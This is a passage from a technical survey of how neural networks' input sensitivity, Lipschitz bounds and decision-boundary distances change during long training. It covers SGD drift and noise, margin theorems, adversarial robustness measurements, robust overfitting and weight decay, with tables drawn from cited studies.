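| Epoch | Largest Jacobian norm at a training example | Steepest slope between two training examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| 1,000 | 1.34 | 0.87 |
| 5,000 | 7.97 | 5.59 |
| 10,000 | 9.93 | 6.36 |
| 50,000 | 19.39 | 8.84 |

The Jacobian norm grew about 22-fold in the first 5,000 epochs and 2.4-fold in the next 45,000. Over those 45,000 epochs, the slope between examples grew only 1.6-fold. Enlarging the outputs alone would have increased both columns by the same factor, so the function must also have changed shape, with its steepest local slope growing faster than the slope between examples. These results come from a single run, and both columns report maxima, which a few unusual examples can determine.

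After the learning rate finished warming up at epoch 2,500, the lower bound followed a power law with an exponent of 0.46, so it grew by a factor of about 2.9 for every tenfold increase in training. A power law eventually outgrows any logarithm, so these networks had probably not reached the late regime that the theory describes. Khromov and Singh stopped training when the norm of the weight gradient fell to 0.01. In the two-weight network of the previous section, the norm reaches that value at a logit gap of only about 5.8.

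The same trend appears in larger models. Khromov and Singh trained three ResNet-50s on ImageNet for 90 epochs with momentum and weight decay, and measured Jacobians on 200,000 of the training images. Their power-law fits from epoch 60 onwards imply that the lower bound grew by about 22% over the last 30 epochs, while the upper bound grew nearly 20-fold. For a vision transformer, they tracked only the lower bound, in one run on 50,000 images.

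None of these factors covers only the growth after a network reaches zero training error. Those for the small networks are measured from random weights, and a standard 90-epoch run on ImageNet does not reach zero training error. Khromov and Singh trained a classifier to 100% accuracy on a two-dimensional toy problem, but for that classifier they compared different estimates at the end of training and did not track how the estimates grew.

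The squared-error runs also suggest that fitting the data accounts for much of the increase. Khromov and Singh first point to the unbounded weights that cross-entropy encourages, but then report similar growth under squared error, with slightly lower bounds. The lower bound was still rising with an exponent of 0.62 after epoch 75,000, at one fifth of the base learning rate used in the cross-entropy runs. Unbounded outputs cannot explain this growth, since the targets limit the outputs on the training set. The two losses should differ later, because once a network fits its targets exactly, the squared-error gradient is zero and the Jacobian stops changing, whereas under cross-entropy the Jacobian continues to grow.

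Khromov and Singh also derive a limit on the growth. If the weight gradient never exceeds B, then T steps with learning rate η move the weights by at most BηT, so the output at any input changes by at most a constant times BηT. They conclude that a bound on the Lipschitz constant grows in proportion to T. But the argument only limits how much outputs differ across the whole data set. It doesn't limit the slope between nearby inputs, because dividing the same permitted change by a very small distance gives an arbitrarily large slope. Using a constant B also makes the bound very loose after interpolation, when the gradients shrink and the weights move far less than BηT.

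### Drift, noise and curvature

*Optimization-Induced Dynamics of Lipschitz Continuity in Neural Networks* (Luo, McDermott and colleagues, 2025) derives an equation for how K, an upper bound on a network's Lipschitz constant, changes under SGD. K is the product of the layers' spectral norms. Because it is only an upper bound, a rise in K does not by itself prove that the Lipschitz constant rose.

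They treat SGD as a continuous process in which time t is the number of steps times the learning rate. The weights move along the negative average gradient and also receive random kicks, because each batch gradient differs from the average. The logarithm of K then obeys

d log K = (μ + κ − ½λ²) dt + λ dB

where dB is a random increment with mean zero and variance dt. The three quantities μ, λ and κ combine contributions from all the layers. For one layer with spectral norm σ, let u and v be the unit vectors for which uᵀWv = σ, so that v is the direction that the layer stretches most. Its contributions are:

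- **Drift, μ.** This is −uᵀGv/σ, where G is the average loss gradient for the layer. It is positive when a gradient step strengthens the direction that the layer already stretches most.
- **Noise, λ.** Its square is η/σ² times the variance of uᵀgv, where g is the batch gradient. It makes K fluctuate from run to run.
- **Curvature, κ.** This is η/(2σ) times the sum of products of the entries of two matrices: the second derivatives of σ with respect to the weights, and the covariances of the batch gradient. It is never negative.

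The curvature term is a systematic effect of random kicks. If a vector of length s gets a small sideways kick of size δ, its length becomes √(s² + δ²), or about s + δ²/(2s). A kick to either side lengthens the vector, so kicks that average to zero still increase its average length. Weights in scale-invariant layers grow for the same geometric reason. The effect on a matrix is stronger when its second-largest singular value is close to its largest, because a small kick then mixes the two directions more easily.

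Luo and colleagues tested the equation on a five-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 200 epochs. The predicted K closely matched the observed K, with and without several common regularisers. Because the predictions used gradients measured throughout training, this agreement supports the continuous approximation and the treatment of noise, but provides little evidence of how those gradients will behave much later in training.

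### Can gradient noise cause unbounded growth?

Luo and colleagues then claim that K grows without bound near convergence. As the loss approaches zero, they set the drift to zero and let the noise term vanish, but keep κ above zero. The expected value of K is K(0) multiplied by the exponential of the accumulated drift and curvature, and they conclude that this expected value goes to infinity.

The claim needs a limit on how fast κ falls, because a quantity can stay positive forever and still have a finite total. The integral of 1/t² from 1 to infinity, for example, is 1. Luo and colleagues do not give such a limit. Their assumptions are also in tension. If λ vanishes because the gradient noise vanishes, κ must vanish too, and faster, since λ is proportional to the size of the noise and κ to its square.

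The rates from earlier sections show what happens when a homogeneous network of degree L separates its training set. They come from gradient flow, so using them here assumes that SGD behaves similarly. The average loss gradient falls like 1/(t (log t)^(1 − 1/L)), and the gradients of individual examples fall at least that fast. Each layer's norm grows like (log t)^(1/L). Dividing the gradient by the norm gives the drift:

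μ ∝ 1/(t log t)

For κ, square the individual gradients and divide by the squared norm. If the largest singular value stays clearly separated from the others, then, up to a constant,

κ ≤ η/(M t² (log t)²)

where M is the batch size. The integral of 1/(t log t) is log log t, which goes to infinity, so K grows like log t. The integral of the bound on κ is finite. So is that of λ², which obeys a bound of the same form. Noise can therefore shift log K by a limited amount, but the slow drift causes the unbounded growth.

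Drift can increase the weight norm far more than the curvature term does. For example, in a linear classifier whose weight norm is log t and whose examples each have a gradient of length 1/t, drift doubles the norm between t = 100 and t = 10,000. With a learning rate of 0.001 and batches of 256, the values in Luo and colleagues' 200-epoch runs, the curvature term adds less than one billionth in total to the norm's logarithm from t = 100 onward.

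If the network cannot separate its training set, the gradient noise need not vanish, and κ can stay positive. But the loss may then have a minimum at finite weights. Noise pushes the weights away from such a minimum and the average gradient pulls them back, so we can no longer safely assume that the drift is zero. Even a permanently positive κ therefore does not guarantee unbounded growth in this case either.

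To observe late training, Luo and colleagues ran the CIFAR-10 network without regularisation for 344,370 steps, or 1,766 epochs. It ended with a training loss of 0.00975 and a training accuracy of 99.996%, so it still mislabelled two of the 50,000 images. Test loss was 2.22 and test accuracy was 68.5%. K was still rising slowly at the end. Drift was the main influence on K throughout. It rose quickly at first, fluctuated, declined, and then levelled off at what they describe as a non-negative constant. The curvature term was typically about a tenth of the size of the drift.

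This supports drift as the main cause of growth, although a curvature term one tenth the size of the drift is far larger than in the linear example. The network was far from the regime of the theorems, with a loss about 700 times the threshold below which Lyu and Li's result applies. At a learning rate of 0.001, the run also covered only about 344 units of time. A few difficult images can still produce large gradients at that stage, and what looks like a plateau over part of a run may be a slow decline. Of the long runs discussed here, this one comes closest to isolating the period after interpolation, although it did not quite reach zero training error.

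Luo and colleagues also varied the order of the training examples, using five random seeds, and found almost no effect on K. This shows that the random fluctuations were small, but it does not test the curvature term, which would raise K by a similar amount under every seed.

### From weight gradients to input gradients

The first layer links weight gradients to input gradients. Write a scalar output, such as the difference between two logits, as f(x) = g(Wx), where W is the first layer's weight matrix. Let δ be the gradient of g with respect to its argument. The chain rule gives

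∇ₓf = Wᵀδ and ∇_W f = δxᵀ

The norm of ∇_W f, taken over all its entries, is ‖δ‖ ‖x‖, and the norm of ∇ₓf is at most ‖W‖ ‖δ‖. Eliminating δ,

‖∇ₓf‖ ≤ ‖W‖ ‖∇_W f‖ / ‖x‖

In the two-weight network with output abx and x = 1, the two sides of the inequality are equal. At a logit gap of 10, the first weight and the gradient of the output with respect to it are both 3.16, and their product is the input slope, 10. In a homogeneous network of degree L, ‖W‖ grows at most like (log t)^(1/L) and the output gradient at most like (log t)^(1 − 1/L), so the inequality allows the input gradient to grow like log t, the expected rate.

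The weight gradient in the inequality is the gradient of the output, not of the loss. The logged loss gradient can be near zero even when the function is steep. If the first layer feeds directly into normalisation, rescaling its weights W leaves the right-hand side unchanged, because ‖∇_W f‖ changes in inverse proportion to ‖W‖.

The same inequality connects the curvature of the loss to the input Jacobian. Suppose the loss is half the squared error and the network fits every example exactly. The matrix of second derivatives of the average loss is then the average of ∇f∇fᵀ, where ∇f is the gradient with respect to all the weights. Its trace, the sum of the curvatures in all directions, is the average of ‖∇f‖². Squaring the first-layer inequality and averaging over the training set gives

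average of ‖x‖² ‖∇ₓf‖² ≤ ‖W‖² × trace

A minimum with low curvature and modest first-layer weights therefore has small input gradients at the training examples. Ma and Ying (2021) built on this relation in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*. Because SGD cannot remain at a minimum that is too sharp for its learning rate, they conclude that the minima where it can remain are ones where the network's output varies slowly with the input. But the inequality works in only one direction, so a sharp minimum may still have small input gradients.

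With cross-entropy, this connection no longer holds after interpolation. In the two-weight network with the exponential loss, as the logit gap grows from 1 to 10, the largest curvature falls from 0.37 to 0.00086 and the input slope rises from 1 to 10. The loss surface becomes flatter while the function becomes steeper because the curvature of the loss includes the same exponentially shrinking factor as its gradient.

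In *On progressive sharpening, flat minima and generalisation*, MacDonald, Valmadre and Lucey (2023) also relate the loss curvature to the input Jacobian. They use this relation to explain progressive sharpening, the tendency of the curvature to rise during training. Under cross-entropy, this explanation can apply only before the network becomes very confident on its training examples.

### Width and label noise

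Larger networks are not always steeper. Khromov and Singh trained convolutional networks of different widths on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and reported the following lower bounds for one random seed. The parameter counts follow from the architecture:

| Width | Parameters | Lower bound on the Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9,985 | 148 |
| 7 | 19,271 | 634 |
| 10 | 38,870 | 756 |
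| 20 | 153,340 | 172 |
| 30 | 343,410 | 124 |
| 40 | 609,080 | 106 |

The bound rises until the number of parameters is close to the number of training examples and then falls. The test loss often follows the same curve, known as double descent. The usual explanation is that when a network has barely enough parameters to fit its data, few solutions exist and they tend to be jagged. A wider network can fit the same points with a smoother function.

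Training time could confound the comparison. Each run stopped when its weight gradient fell to 0.01 or after 5,000 epochs, so networks less able to fit the data may have trained longer and developed larger logits. But Khromov and Singh found a similar peak under squared error, where the targets limit the output scale, so larger logits cannot be the whole explanation. The pattern also has an exception in fully connected networks on MNIST1D, where the upper bound started to rise again at very large widths.

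Label noise also has a non-monotonic effect. Khromov and Singh shuffled between 0% and 100% of the CIFAR-10 labels and found that the lower bound on the Lipschitz constant first rose with the noise, then fell. A network that memorises random labels has to change its output abruptly between similar images. When there is too much noise to memorise, the network does better to predict nearly the same thing everywhere, and a constant function has a Lipschitz constant of zero. The turning point came at higher noise levels in wider networks.

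When Luo and colleagues trained a small fully connected network on MNIST with increasing shares of random labels, they found only a steady decline in K. Their theory predicts this because it assumes that random labels contribute no average gradient. That assumption is reasonable while the network is learning only the overall pattern, but not once it starts to memorise individual labels. The two studies also measure different bounds, so their results do not necessarily conflict.

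### Steepness and performance on new data

Among the 2,160 networks that Novak and colleagues trained to 100% training accuracy, those with a smaller probability Jacobian at test points tended to generalise better. Training on random labels or with the full training set in every step was associated with larger Jacobians, and data augmentation with smaller ones. The Jacobian at an individual test point also helped predict whether the network would classify that point correctly.

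These comparisons are between fully trained networks, so they do not imply that a single network gets worse as its Jacobian grows during training. In Soudry and colleagues' long training run, for example, the validation error fell slightly while the last layer's weights grew.

Khromov and Singh show that, under squared error, the variation in a network's predictions across random seeds cannot exceed a quantity that grows with the square of the Lipschitz constant. In their MNIST1D experiments, this variation accounted for most of the double-descent curve in the test loss. The bound was loose, however, and a network with a large Lipschitz constant could still make similar predictions across seeds.

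### Depth and normalisation

Training can reverse the effect of depth on steepness. Khromov and Singh compared fully connected networks with one to five hidden layers of 64 units. From two layers upwards, adding layers reduced the lower bound at initialisation but raised it after training. In their power-law fits, going from two to five layers cut the bound to about a tenth in untrained networks and multiplied it by about six in trained ones. Measurements at initialisation therefore do not reliably predict how sensitive a trained network will be.

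In *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization*, Soleymani, Hosseinpourkhoshkbari and colleagues prove that normalisation layers can make a network's Lipschitz constant, its worst-case sensitivity to changes in the input, grow exponentially with depth. This can happen even if every weight matrix has a spectral norm of at most 1 and the network has no nonlinear activations. Without normalisation, such a network would be linear and could not increase the distance between any two inputs.

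A two-feature example shows how batch normalisation, which divides each feature by its standard deviation over a batch, can make gradients with respect to the inputs grow. Suppose the two features are always equal across the training data, so the data vary only along the direction (1, 1). Suppose also that each weight matrix halves changes along this direction and leaves changes along the perpendicular direction, (1, −1), unchanged, so its spectral norm is 1. Normalisation then doubles both features to restore their standard deviation. This returns variation along (1, 1) to its original size but doubles any change along (1, −1) at every layer, making it about a million times larger after 20 layers.

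Soleymani and colleagues used MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 to test a prediction based on this kind of difference. Perturbations that introduced new directions into an input reduced accuracy, confidence and margins much more than equally large perturbations within the input's existing directions. Their theorem shows that keeping the weight norms small does not guarantee low sensitivity in a normalised network. Because the theorem concerns depth, not training time, it does not show that sensitivity explodes after interpolation.

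## Whether longer training moves the decision boundary away from the data

A network can become steeper while its decision boundary moves away from the data. Scaling up the outputs does not move the boundary, so only a change in the direction of the weights can. The margin theorem describes the direction the weights approach, but a larger margin in weight space does not guarantee that the boundary is farther from the data. Experiments that measure this distance in input space have given conflicting results about which way the boundary moves.

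### Distances measured after zero error

In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) trained three kinds of network (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) on seven image data sets, from MNIST to ImageNet, for 350 epochs (300 for ImageNet). They counted the error as zero once training accuracy reached 99.9% (99.6% for ImageNet), because mislabelled images can make a perfect fit impossible.

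For each of the 21 combinations of network and data set, DeepFool altered 100 test images until the network changed their labels. The ratio ‖r(x)‖/‖x‖, where r(x) is the change made to image x, was then averaged over the 100 images. Between the first zero-error epoch and the last, this ratio rose by a median of 0.0252 and a mean of 0.2452. A CIFAR image has 3,072 standardised values and therefore a norm of about 55, so the median rise adds about 1.4 to the length of the change, or 0.025 standard deviations per value if spread evenly.

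The mean is almost ten times the median, so a minority of the combinations must have gained far more than the rest. Eleven of the 21 gained at most 0.0252, so the other ten gained at least 0.49 on average, nearly half the norm of the image. These large gains may be overstated, because DeepFool's path gives only an upper bound on the distance, and that bound also rises if the path becomes less direct.

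The networks were trained with momentum 0.9 and weight decay 0.0005 (0.0001 for ImageNet), and the learning rate was divided by ten twice during each run. The experiment therefore represents ordinary training well, but it does not separate margin maximisation from the effects of weight decay or a falling learning rate.

Papyan and colleagues connect the gain to a pattern they call neural collapse. Late in training, the last-layer features of all the training examples in a class converge to a single point, the class mean. The class means end up at equal distances from their common centre and from one another, and the network assigns each input to the nearest one. If the means lie at distance R from the centre and there are C classes, a collapsed training example is at distance

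R √(C / (2(C − 1)))

from the boundary in feature space. For ten classes this is 0.75R, the largest value that ten equally treated classes can have.

Symmetry in the last layer does not determine the distance to the boundary in input space, because the earlier layers can turn small input changes into large feature changes. If those layers stretch distances by a factor of at most K, the boundary is at least 0.75R/K from the training image, and this bound increases only if R grows faster than K. Papyan and colleagues ran DeepFool on test images, whose features also need not be close to their class means.

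### Attacks on successive checkpoints

Lyu and Li tested robustness on their bias-free MNIST network, which they had trained without momentum. They compared five checkpoints from after the network reached zero training error, with training losses from 10⁻¹⁰ down to 10⁻⁸⁸². At each checkpoint, they used an attack by Carlini and Wagner to search for the smallest change that would make the network mislabel each image, then calculated the share of images for which that change was longer than a given ε.

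On the training set, this share rose from each checkpoint to the next for ε below about 0.3. At larger ε it rose over the first four checkpoints, but the fifth was little or no better than the fourth, depending on the distance. On test images, longer training made almost no difference for ε below 0.2 but clearly raised the share at larger ε. The curves kept the same shapes when Lyu and Li varied the attack's settings.

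Between the fourth and fifth checkpoints the normalised margin grew 2.6-fold, but robustness improved little further. Lyu and Li suggest that the network's local Lipschitz constant also changed, which would make the margin a less reliable measure of distance to the decision boundary. Ordinary training also could not achieve these gains in any practical amount of time. With a constant learning rate the loss falls roughly like 1/t, so reaching 10⁻¹²⁰, the loss at the fourth checkpoint, would take on the order of 10¹²⁰ units of time. Lyu and Li reached it in 935 epochs by raising the learning rate as the loss fell.

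### Robustness that appears late

Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, report much larger gains. They measured accuracy under PGD attack throughout training and found that it often began to rise long after test accuracy had levelled off, which they call delayed robustness. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack started rising after about 10,000 steps and almost matched ordinary test accuracy after 200,000.

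Humayun and colleagues base their explanation on the places where ReLU units switch on or off, which divide the input space into regions where the network is linear. They counted how many units switch within a small neighbourhood of each data point. The count typically fell at first, rose until the network fitted its training set, then fell again as the switching surfaces moved away from the data and gathered near the decision boundary. Robustness began to appear during this second fall, which they call region migration. It came earlier in wider or deeper networks and with more training data, and later when the network had to memorise random labels.

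However, large linear regions don't guarantee a distant boundary. A linear classifier has no switching surfaces, and its boundary can still pass arbitrarily close to the data. Region migration does change where the function bends. If the network is nearly flat around the data and steep only near the boundary, an example can have a large gap and a small gradient, and then the boundary is far away.

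A more serious doubt is that accuracy under the PGD attack could rise late in training even if the boundary stayed where it was. Most of these networks were trained with Adam and no weight decay, which can let the logits grow very large. Rounding can then weaken the attack by removing some or all of the gradient that PGD follows.

Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, partly checked this with AutoAttack, which includes an attack that does not depend on output scale. A residual network trained on MNIST still became robust to perturbations of size 0.03 late in training. Vanishing gradients are therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, but 0.03 is the smallest size that Humayun and colleagues tried. Fahradyan and colleagues also found late robustness with AutoAttack in two language models, but those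 models do not reach zero training error, so they are weaker evidence about training after interpolation.

They attribute region migration to massive activations, a few hidden values that become orders of magnitude larger than the others. The distance from a hidden vector h to a unit's switching surface is |w·h + b|/‖w‖. If one coordinate of h is huge and the unit's weight on it is not too small, that coordinate dominates the numerator and moves h away from the surface.

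Fahradyan and colleagues set the four largest activations to zero in a small language model trained on Shakespeare. The share of predictions that survived an attack fell from 59% to 2%, whereas removing four random activations reduced it only to 57%. But removing the largest ones also cut accuracy without an attack from 63% to 26%. The network clearly depends on these activations, but removing them does so much general damage that the experiment cannot show that their main role is to provide robustness.

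Humayun and colleagues found that adding batch normalisation to networks trained on CIFAR-10 removed or greatly delayed the robustness that appears late in training. Papyan and colleagues used batch normalisation in their VGG networks, yet found that robustness improved after zero error. Both findings can be true, because the average distance to the decision boundary can grow without many images becoming safe from an attack of a fixed size.

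### Measurements in which the boundary approaches

In *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020) found that the decision boundary moved closer to the data as training continued. After every epoch, they used DeepFool to estimate the distance to the boundary for 1,000 training and 1,000 test images. In a convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small images of clothing, the average distance jumped after the first epoch and then declined over the remaining 39. Training and test images were about equally far from the boundary throughout.

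Most of that run took place before the network reached zero training error. Mickisch and colleagues note that the cross-entropy loss pulls the boundary towards misclassified images until it crosses them, which leaves those images correctly classified but close to the boundary. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the boundary also moved closer, on average, to images that were already correctly classified. The distance to the boundary also fell slightly for a fully connected network on MNIST, even though its training and test errors had quickly dropped almost to zero.

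*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) reports that, for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the average distance from test images to the decision boundary fell sharply in the first few epochs and then fluctuated without falling further.

Part of the disagreement may come from timing, since Papyan and colleagues count gains only from the first epoch with effectively zero error. A declining average distance is also compatible with margin maximisation, since the average fell while the margin grew in the earlier two-point example.

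### A large margin with a nearby boundary

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, proved that margin maximisation can itself lead to a nearby boundary. They consider two-layer ReLU networks with biases and m training examples in d dimensions, all of length √d. Each class contains at least a fixed share of the examples. If p is the largest absolute inner product between two different examples, the data must also satisfy

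m ≤ (d + 1) / (3(p + 1))

so the examples must be few and nearly orthogonal. Under these conditions, at every KKT point of the margin problem, a change of length at most a constant times √(d/m) flips the label of any training example. The same change, up to sign, works for all of them.

Yet a robust network exists for the same data. It has one neuron per example, with a negative bias that keeps the neuron off except near that example. To change this network's predicted label, an example must move at least a distance proportional to √d. No network can do better by more than a constant factor, because the examples are at most 2√d apart. When d = 10,000, √d is 100. If the examples are nearly orthogonal and their number grows in proportion to d, the change that flips the trained network's label stays bounded in length however large d becomes.

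Vardi and colleagues illustrate the conflict with d orthogonal examples, half in each class. The table below compares networks for d = 100 that all give every example a logit gap of exactly 1. The first two come from their paper, and the third uses one neuron per class, with weights proportional to the sum of that class's examples. The normalised margin is the gap divided by the squared weight norm, after rescaling each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights to minimise the norm without changing the output.

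| Network | Normalised margin | Boundary distance |
|---|---|---|
| One neuron per example, with negative biases | 0.0049 | 5 |
| One neuron per example, no biases | 0.050 | 1.4 |
| One neuron per class, no biases | 0.35 | 1 |

The network with the smallest margin is the most robust. Its biases keep the boundary far from the data, but the biases and the larger incoming weights needed to overcome them increase the weight norm, which lowers the margin. Removing the biases raises the margin tenfold. Each example then lies exactly at the threshold where the neurons for the other examples activate, so a small step towards all the examples of the opposite class activates 50 neurons at once, and their small contributions add up to change the label. Sharing one neuron among all the examples of a class reduces the weight norm further and moves the boundary even closer to the data.

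The general proof also relies on many small effects adding up. At a KKT point, each neuron's incoming weights are a combination of training examples. The proof considers moving an input x along the sum of all the examples, each multiplied by its label. This direction overlaps with every example that contributes to a neuron, and the overlaps hardly cancel because the examples are nearly orthogonal. The effects on the output therefore add up over m examples, while the length of the sum grows only like √m. As m grows, a shorter step is enough to change the predicted label.

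The theorem applies to any width and any starting point from which gradient flow drives the loss to zero, so it covers a network that starts with the robust weights, scaled up until its loss is below the threshold of the margin theorem. Every KKT point is non-robust, and further training must eventually turn those weights towards one, so longer training moves the boundary towards the data in this setting.

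The conditions on the data are very restrictive. MNIST images have 784 pixels, and for images of that size the conditions allow at most 261 examples, even if the images are perfectly orthogonal. Vardi and colleagues impose the conditions only on the examples with the smallest gap, but their conclusion then covers only those examples.

They also trained networks on up to d^1.5 random points with random labels, or about 31,600 points for d = 1,000. A change much shorter than √d, in a single direction, still flipped every example whose gap was within 10% of the smallest. In the runs with larger training sets, at least 92% of the examples had such a gap. The results were nearly the same for widths from 100 to 8,000. These experiments show that the bound on m is stricter than it needs to be, but random labels on random points have little in common with natural images.

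### Which data and networks lead to robust solutions

Clustered data are closer to real classes, which often contain several distinct kinds of example. In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) study k clusters with orthogonal centres of length √d and Gaussian noise around each centre. Each of the two labels covers several clusters. They prove that a two-layer ReLU network with small initial weights learns neurons that each point towards an average of the cluster centres, as in the last row of the table.

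An attacker can exploit the average by moving an input slightly against every feature included in it. A change of order √(d/k) is enough, whereas a network with a separate neuron for each cluster would withstand changes of order √d. With k = 100 clusters, these sizes differ by a factor of about ten, up to constants. The proof covers gradient descent run for a finite time from small initial weights, so the weakness is present well before the weights approach a KKT point. Stopping earlier in the slow final phase would therefore not avoid it.

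Li and colleagues also prove that more detailed labels remove the problem. If the network trains to recognise each cluster separately and only then merges the clusters into two classes, it learns the individual features and becomes as robust as the data allow, up to a constant factor. In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, more detailed labels improved robustness under standard training. A robust classifier exists in either case, but nothing in the binary labels makes gradient descent keep the features separate.

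The activation function also matters. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, cite a 2025 proof by Min and Vidal that gradient flow does find robust solutions on clustered data when a shallow network uses polynomial ReLU activations. Gradient descent's implicit bias towards large margins is therefore not inherently good or bad for robustness.

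A network may also train for a long time without its weights moving far. *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (Wang, Mianjy and colleagues, 2022) covers wide two-layer networks in which each neuron's incoming weights stay within a constant times 1/√n of their random starting values, where n is the width. For inputs of length 1 in d dimensions, the paper proves that moving the input by about 1/√d in a single gradient step changes the predicted label with high probability. Random weights produce an output of order 1 but an input gradient of order √d, and both hardly change when the weights move so little.

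This holds for any training algorithm, including adversarial training, as long as the weights stay that close to their starting values. Multiplying all the weights by a constant doesn't help, because it doesn't move the boundary. A network can avoid this result only if its weights change direction substantially. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, accuracy under attack rose as they let the weights move further. Long training could therefore help, although how far the weights move also depends on their initial scale and the learning rate.

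### How fast gradient descent approaches the best boundary

Smorodinsky and colleagues study a case in which the margin-maximising solution is also the most robust one. Their network has two ReLU neurons and one input:

f(x) = max(0, w₁x + b₁) − max(0, w₂x + b₂)

The training set has two examples, x = −1 with label −1 and x = 1 with label +1. The loss is exponential, and the output weights are fixed. The best boundary is at zero, at distance 1 from both examples.

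They prove that gradient descent converges to this boundary, but very slowly. For a fixed learning rate of at most 0.5 and almost every starting point with an average loss below 0.5,

1 − boundary distance = Θ(1/ln t)

where t is the number of steps. The notation Θ means that the shortfall lies between two constant multiples of 1/ln t once t is large. According to Smorodinsky and colleagues, this is the first explicit lower bound of its kind for a nonlinear network.

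The proof first shows that each neuron eventually responds to only one example. From then on, every step adds the same amount to w₁ and b₁, so w₁ − b₁ stays constant, as does w₂ + b₂. The boundary is at

x* = (b₂ − b₁) / (w₁ − w₂)

The numerator converges to a constant that depends on the starting weights and is nonzero for almost all of them. The denominator grows like ln t, so the boundary approaches zero only through the logarithmic growth of the weights.

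Under a standard initialisation the biases start at zero, which puts the boundary at exactly x = 0 whenever the weights have the right signs. Training then moves it away from the optimum before bringing it back. For starting weights w₁ = 2.8 and w₂ = −0.25, gradient flow gives these values:

| Time | Loss | Boundary distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.42 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.063 | 0.81 |
| 30 | 0.027 | 0.79 |
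| 10⁴ | 0.0001 | 0.88 |
| 10⁶ | 0.000001 | 0.92 |
| 10¹² | 10⁻¹² | 0.96 |

The network labels both examples correctly at every time in the table. Training brings the boundary closer to the data until time 30 and then moves it away, so the trend seen in an experiment depends on when it starts and stops. While the boundary is moving away, the output there becomes steeper.

Smorodinsky and colleagues call the convergence prohibitively slow. In about 10% of the runs that fit the data, the numerator settled above 1. Getting the boundary within 0.01 of the optimum in those runs requires w₁ − w₂ to exceed 100, which takes on the order of e^100, or 10⁴³, units of time. But a good boundary requires far less precision. In the table the distance never drops below 0.79, and their bound for finite times, which covers starting weights like these, limits the shortfall to about 0.024 at time 7. Slow convergence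 keeps the network short of the optimum but doesn't leave it fragile, whereas in the setting of Vardi and colleagues even infinite training ends at a fragile solution.

### Improvement without robustness

Papyan and colleagues compared two epochs of the same run, while Vardi and colleagues compared the network at the end of training with the best network that could fit the data. Both results can therefore be true of a single run. For example, the distance to the boundary could rise from 0.5 to 1 during training and still fall short of the 5 that another network could achieve.

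The same holds for image classifiers in practice. The standard ResNet-50 that Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba tested had zero accuracy under AutoAttack. Distances like those Papyan and colleagues measured can increase steadily in such a network while almost every image remains easy to attack. The theorems on two-layer networks offer possible reasons, such as feature averaging, but they do not predict how the distance changes during training in a deep network trained on natural images.

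### When robustness itself overfits

Adversarial training directly targets the distance between the data and the decision boundary. For each training image, an attack such as PGD searches for the small change that raises the loss most, and training then updates the weights to reduce the loss on the changed image. In the Fashion-MNIST experiments by Mickisch and colleagues, replacing half of each batch with such images kept the average distance much larger. On MNIST, the distance even rose slightly during training and was nearly twice that of the standard network.

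Training longer can nevertheless make adversarially trained networks less robust on new images. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, tracked robust test error, the share of test images that a network mislabels under attack. On CIFAR-10 it reached its minimum shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, at epoch 100, and then climbed. The same happened on other data sets:

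| Data set | Largest change per pixel | Lowest robust test error | Robust test error at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

The lowest values are slightly too low, because Rice and colleagues picked them using the test set. That bias is unlikely to account for gaps of more than six points. Vanishing gradients can't explain the increase either, since they would make PGD weaker and the measured error lower.

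The loss on attacked training images continued to fall while the loss on attacked test images rose. The network was learning to withstand attacks on its training images, but this protection did not carry over to new ones. Larger networks did not prevent the problem, and smoother learning-rate schedules smoothed the curves but gave a worse minimum. Weight penalties and data augmentation did no better on their own than stopping early. Only semi-supervised training with extra unlabelled images did better at some epochs, but its results varied widely between epochs.

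These results also cast doubt on the largest gains that Humayun and colleagues reported. The smallest perturbation they tested, 0.03, is close to 8/255, where adversarial training reached a robust accuracy of at most 56.8%. A standard network whose accuracy under attack nearly equals its test accuracy would approach or exceed that figure, unless its test accuracy was low. Confirming gains of that size would require testing the same CIFAR-10 networks with a stronger attack.

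In several experiments, continuing standard training after zero training error moved the decision boundary away from the data, but the gains were mostly small or depended on the attack. Adversarial training produces much larger distances. The best way to choose the number of epochs for adversarial training is to attack held-out images during training, because the training loss does not show when robustness on new images starts to decline.

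## What weight decay does to output scale and sensitivity

Most of the margin theorems assume training without weight decay, but image classifiers are usually trained with it. Weight decay stops the outputs from growing beyond a finite scale, and it can move the decision boundary. Either effect can lower the norm of the input Jacobian.

### The scale at which growth stops

In the one-weight model, w is the logit gap of a single example and the loss is log(1 + e^−w). With weight decay of strength λ, gradient flow follows

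dw/dt = 1/(1 + e^w) − λw

The push from the loss fades exponentially as w grows, while the pull from the decay increases in proportion to w. Growth ends where the two are equal:

1/(1 + e^w) = λw

| Weight decay λ | Logit gap at the balance | Training loss | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 3.9 | 0.020 | 41 |
| 0.0005 | 5.8 | 0.0029 | 290 |
| 0.00005 | 7.8 | 0.00039 | 2,260 |

The response time is how long a small deviation from the balance takes to shrink by a factor of about 2.7. At a learning rate of 0.1, the longest of these times is about 22,600 steps, or 58 epochs on CIFAR-10 with batches of 128. A network with weak weight decay may therefore not reach its balance if the schedule cuts the learning rate early.

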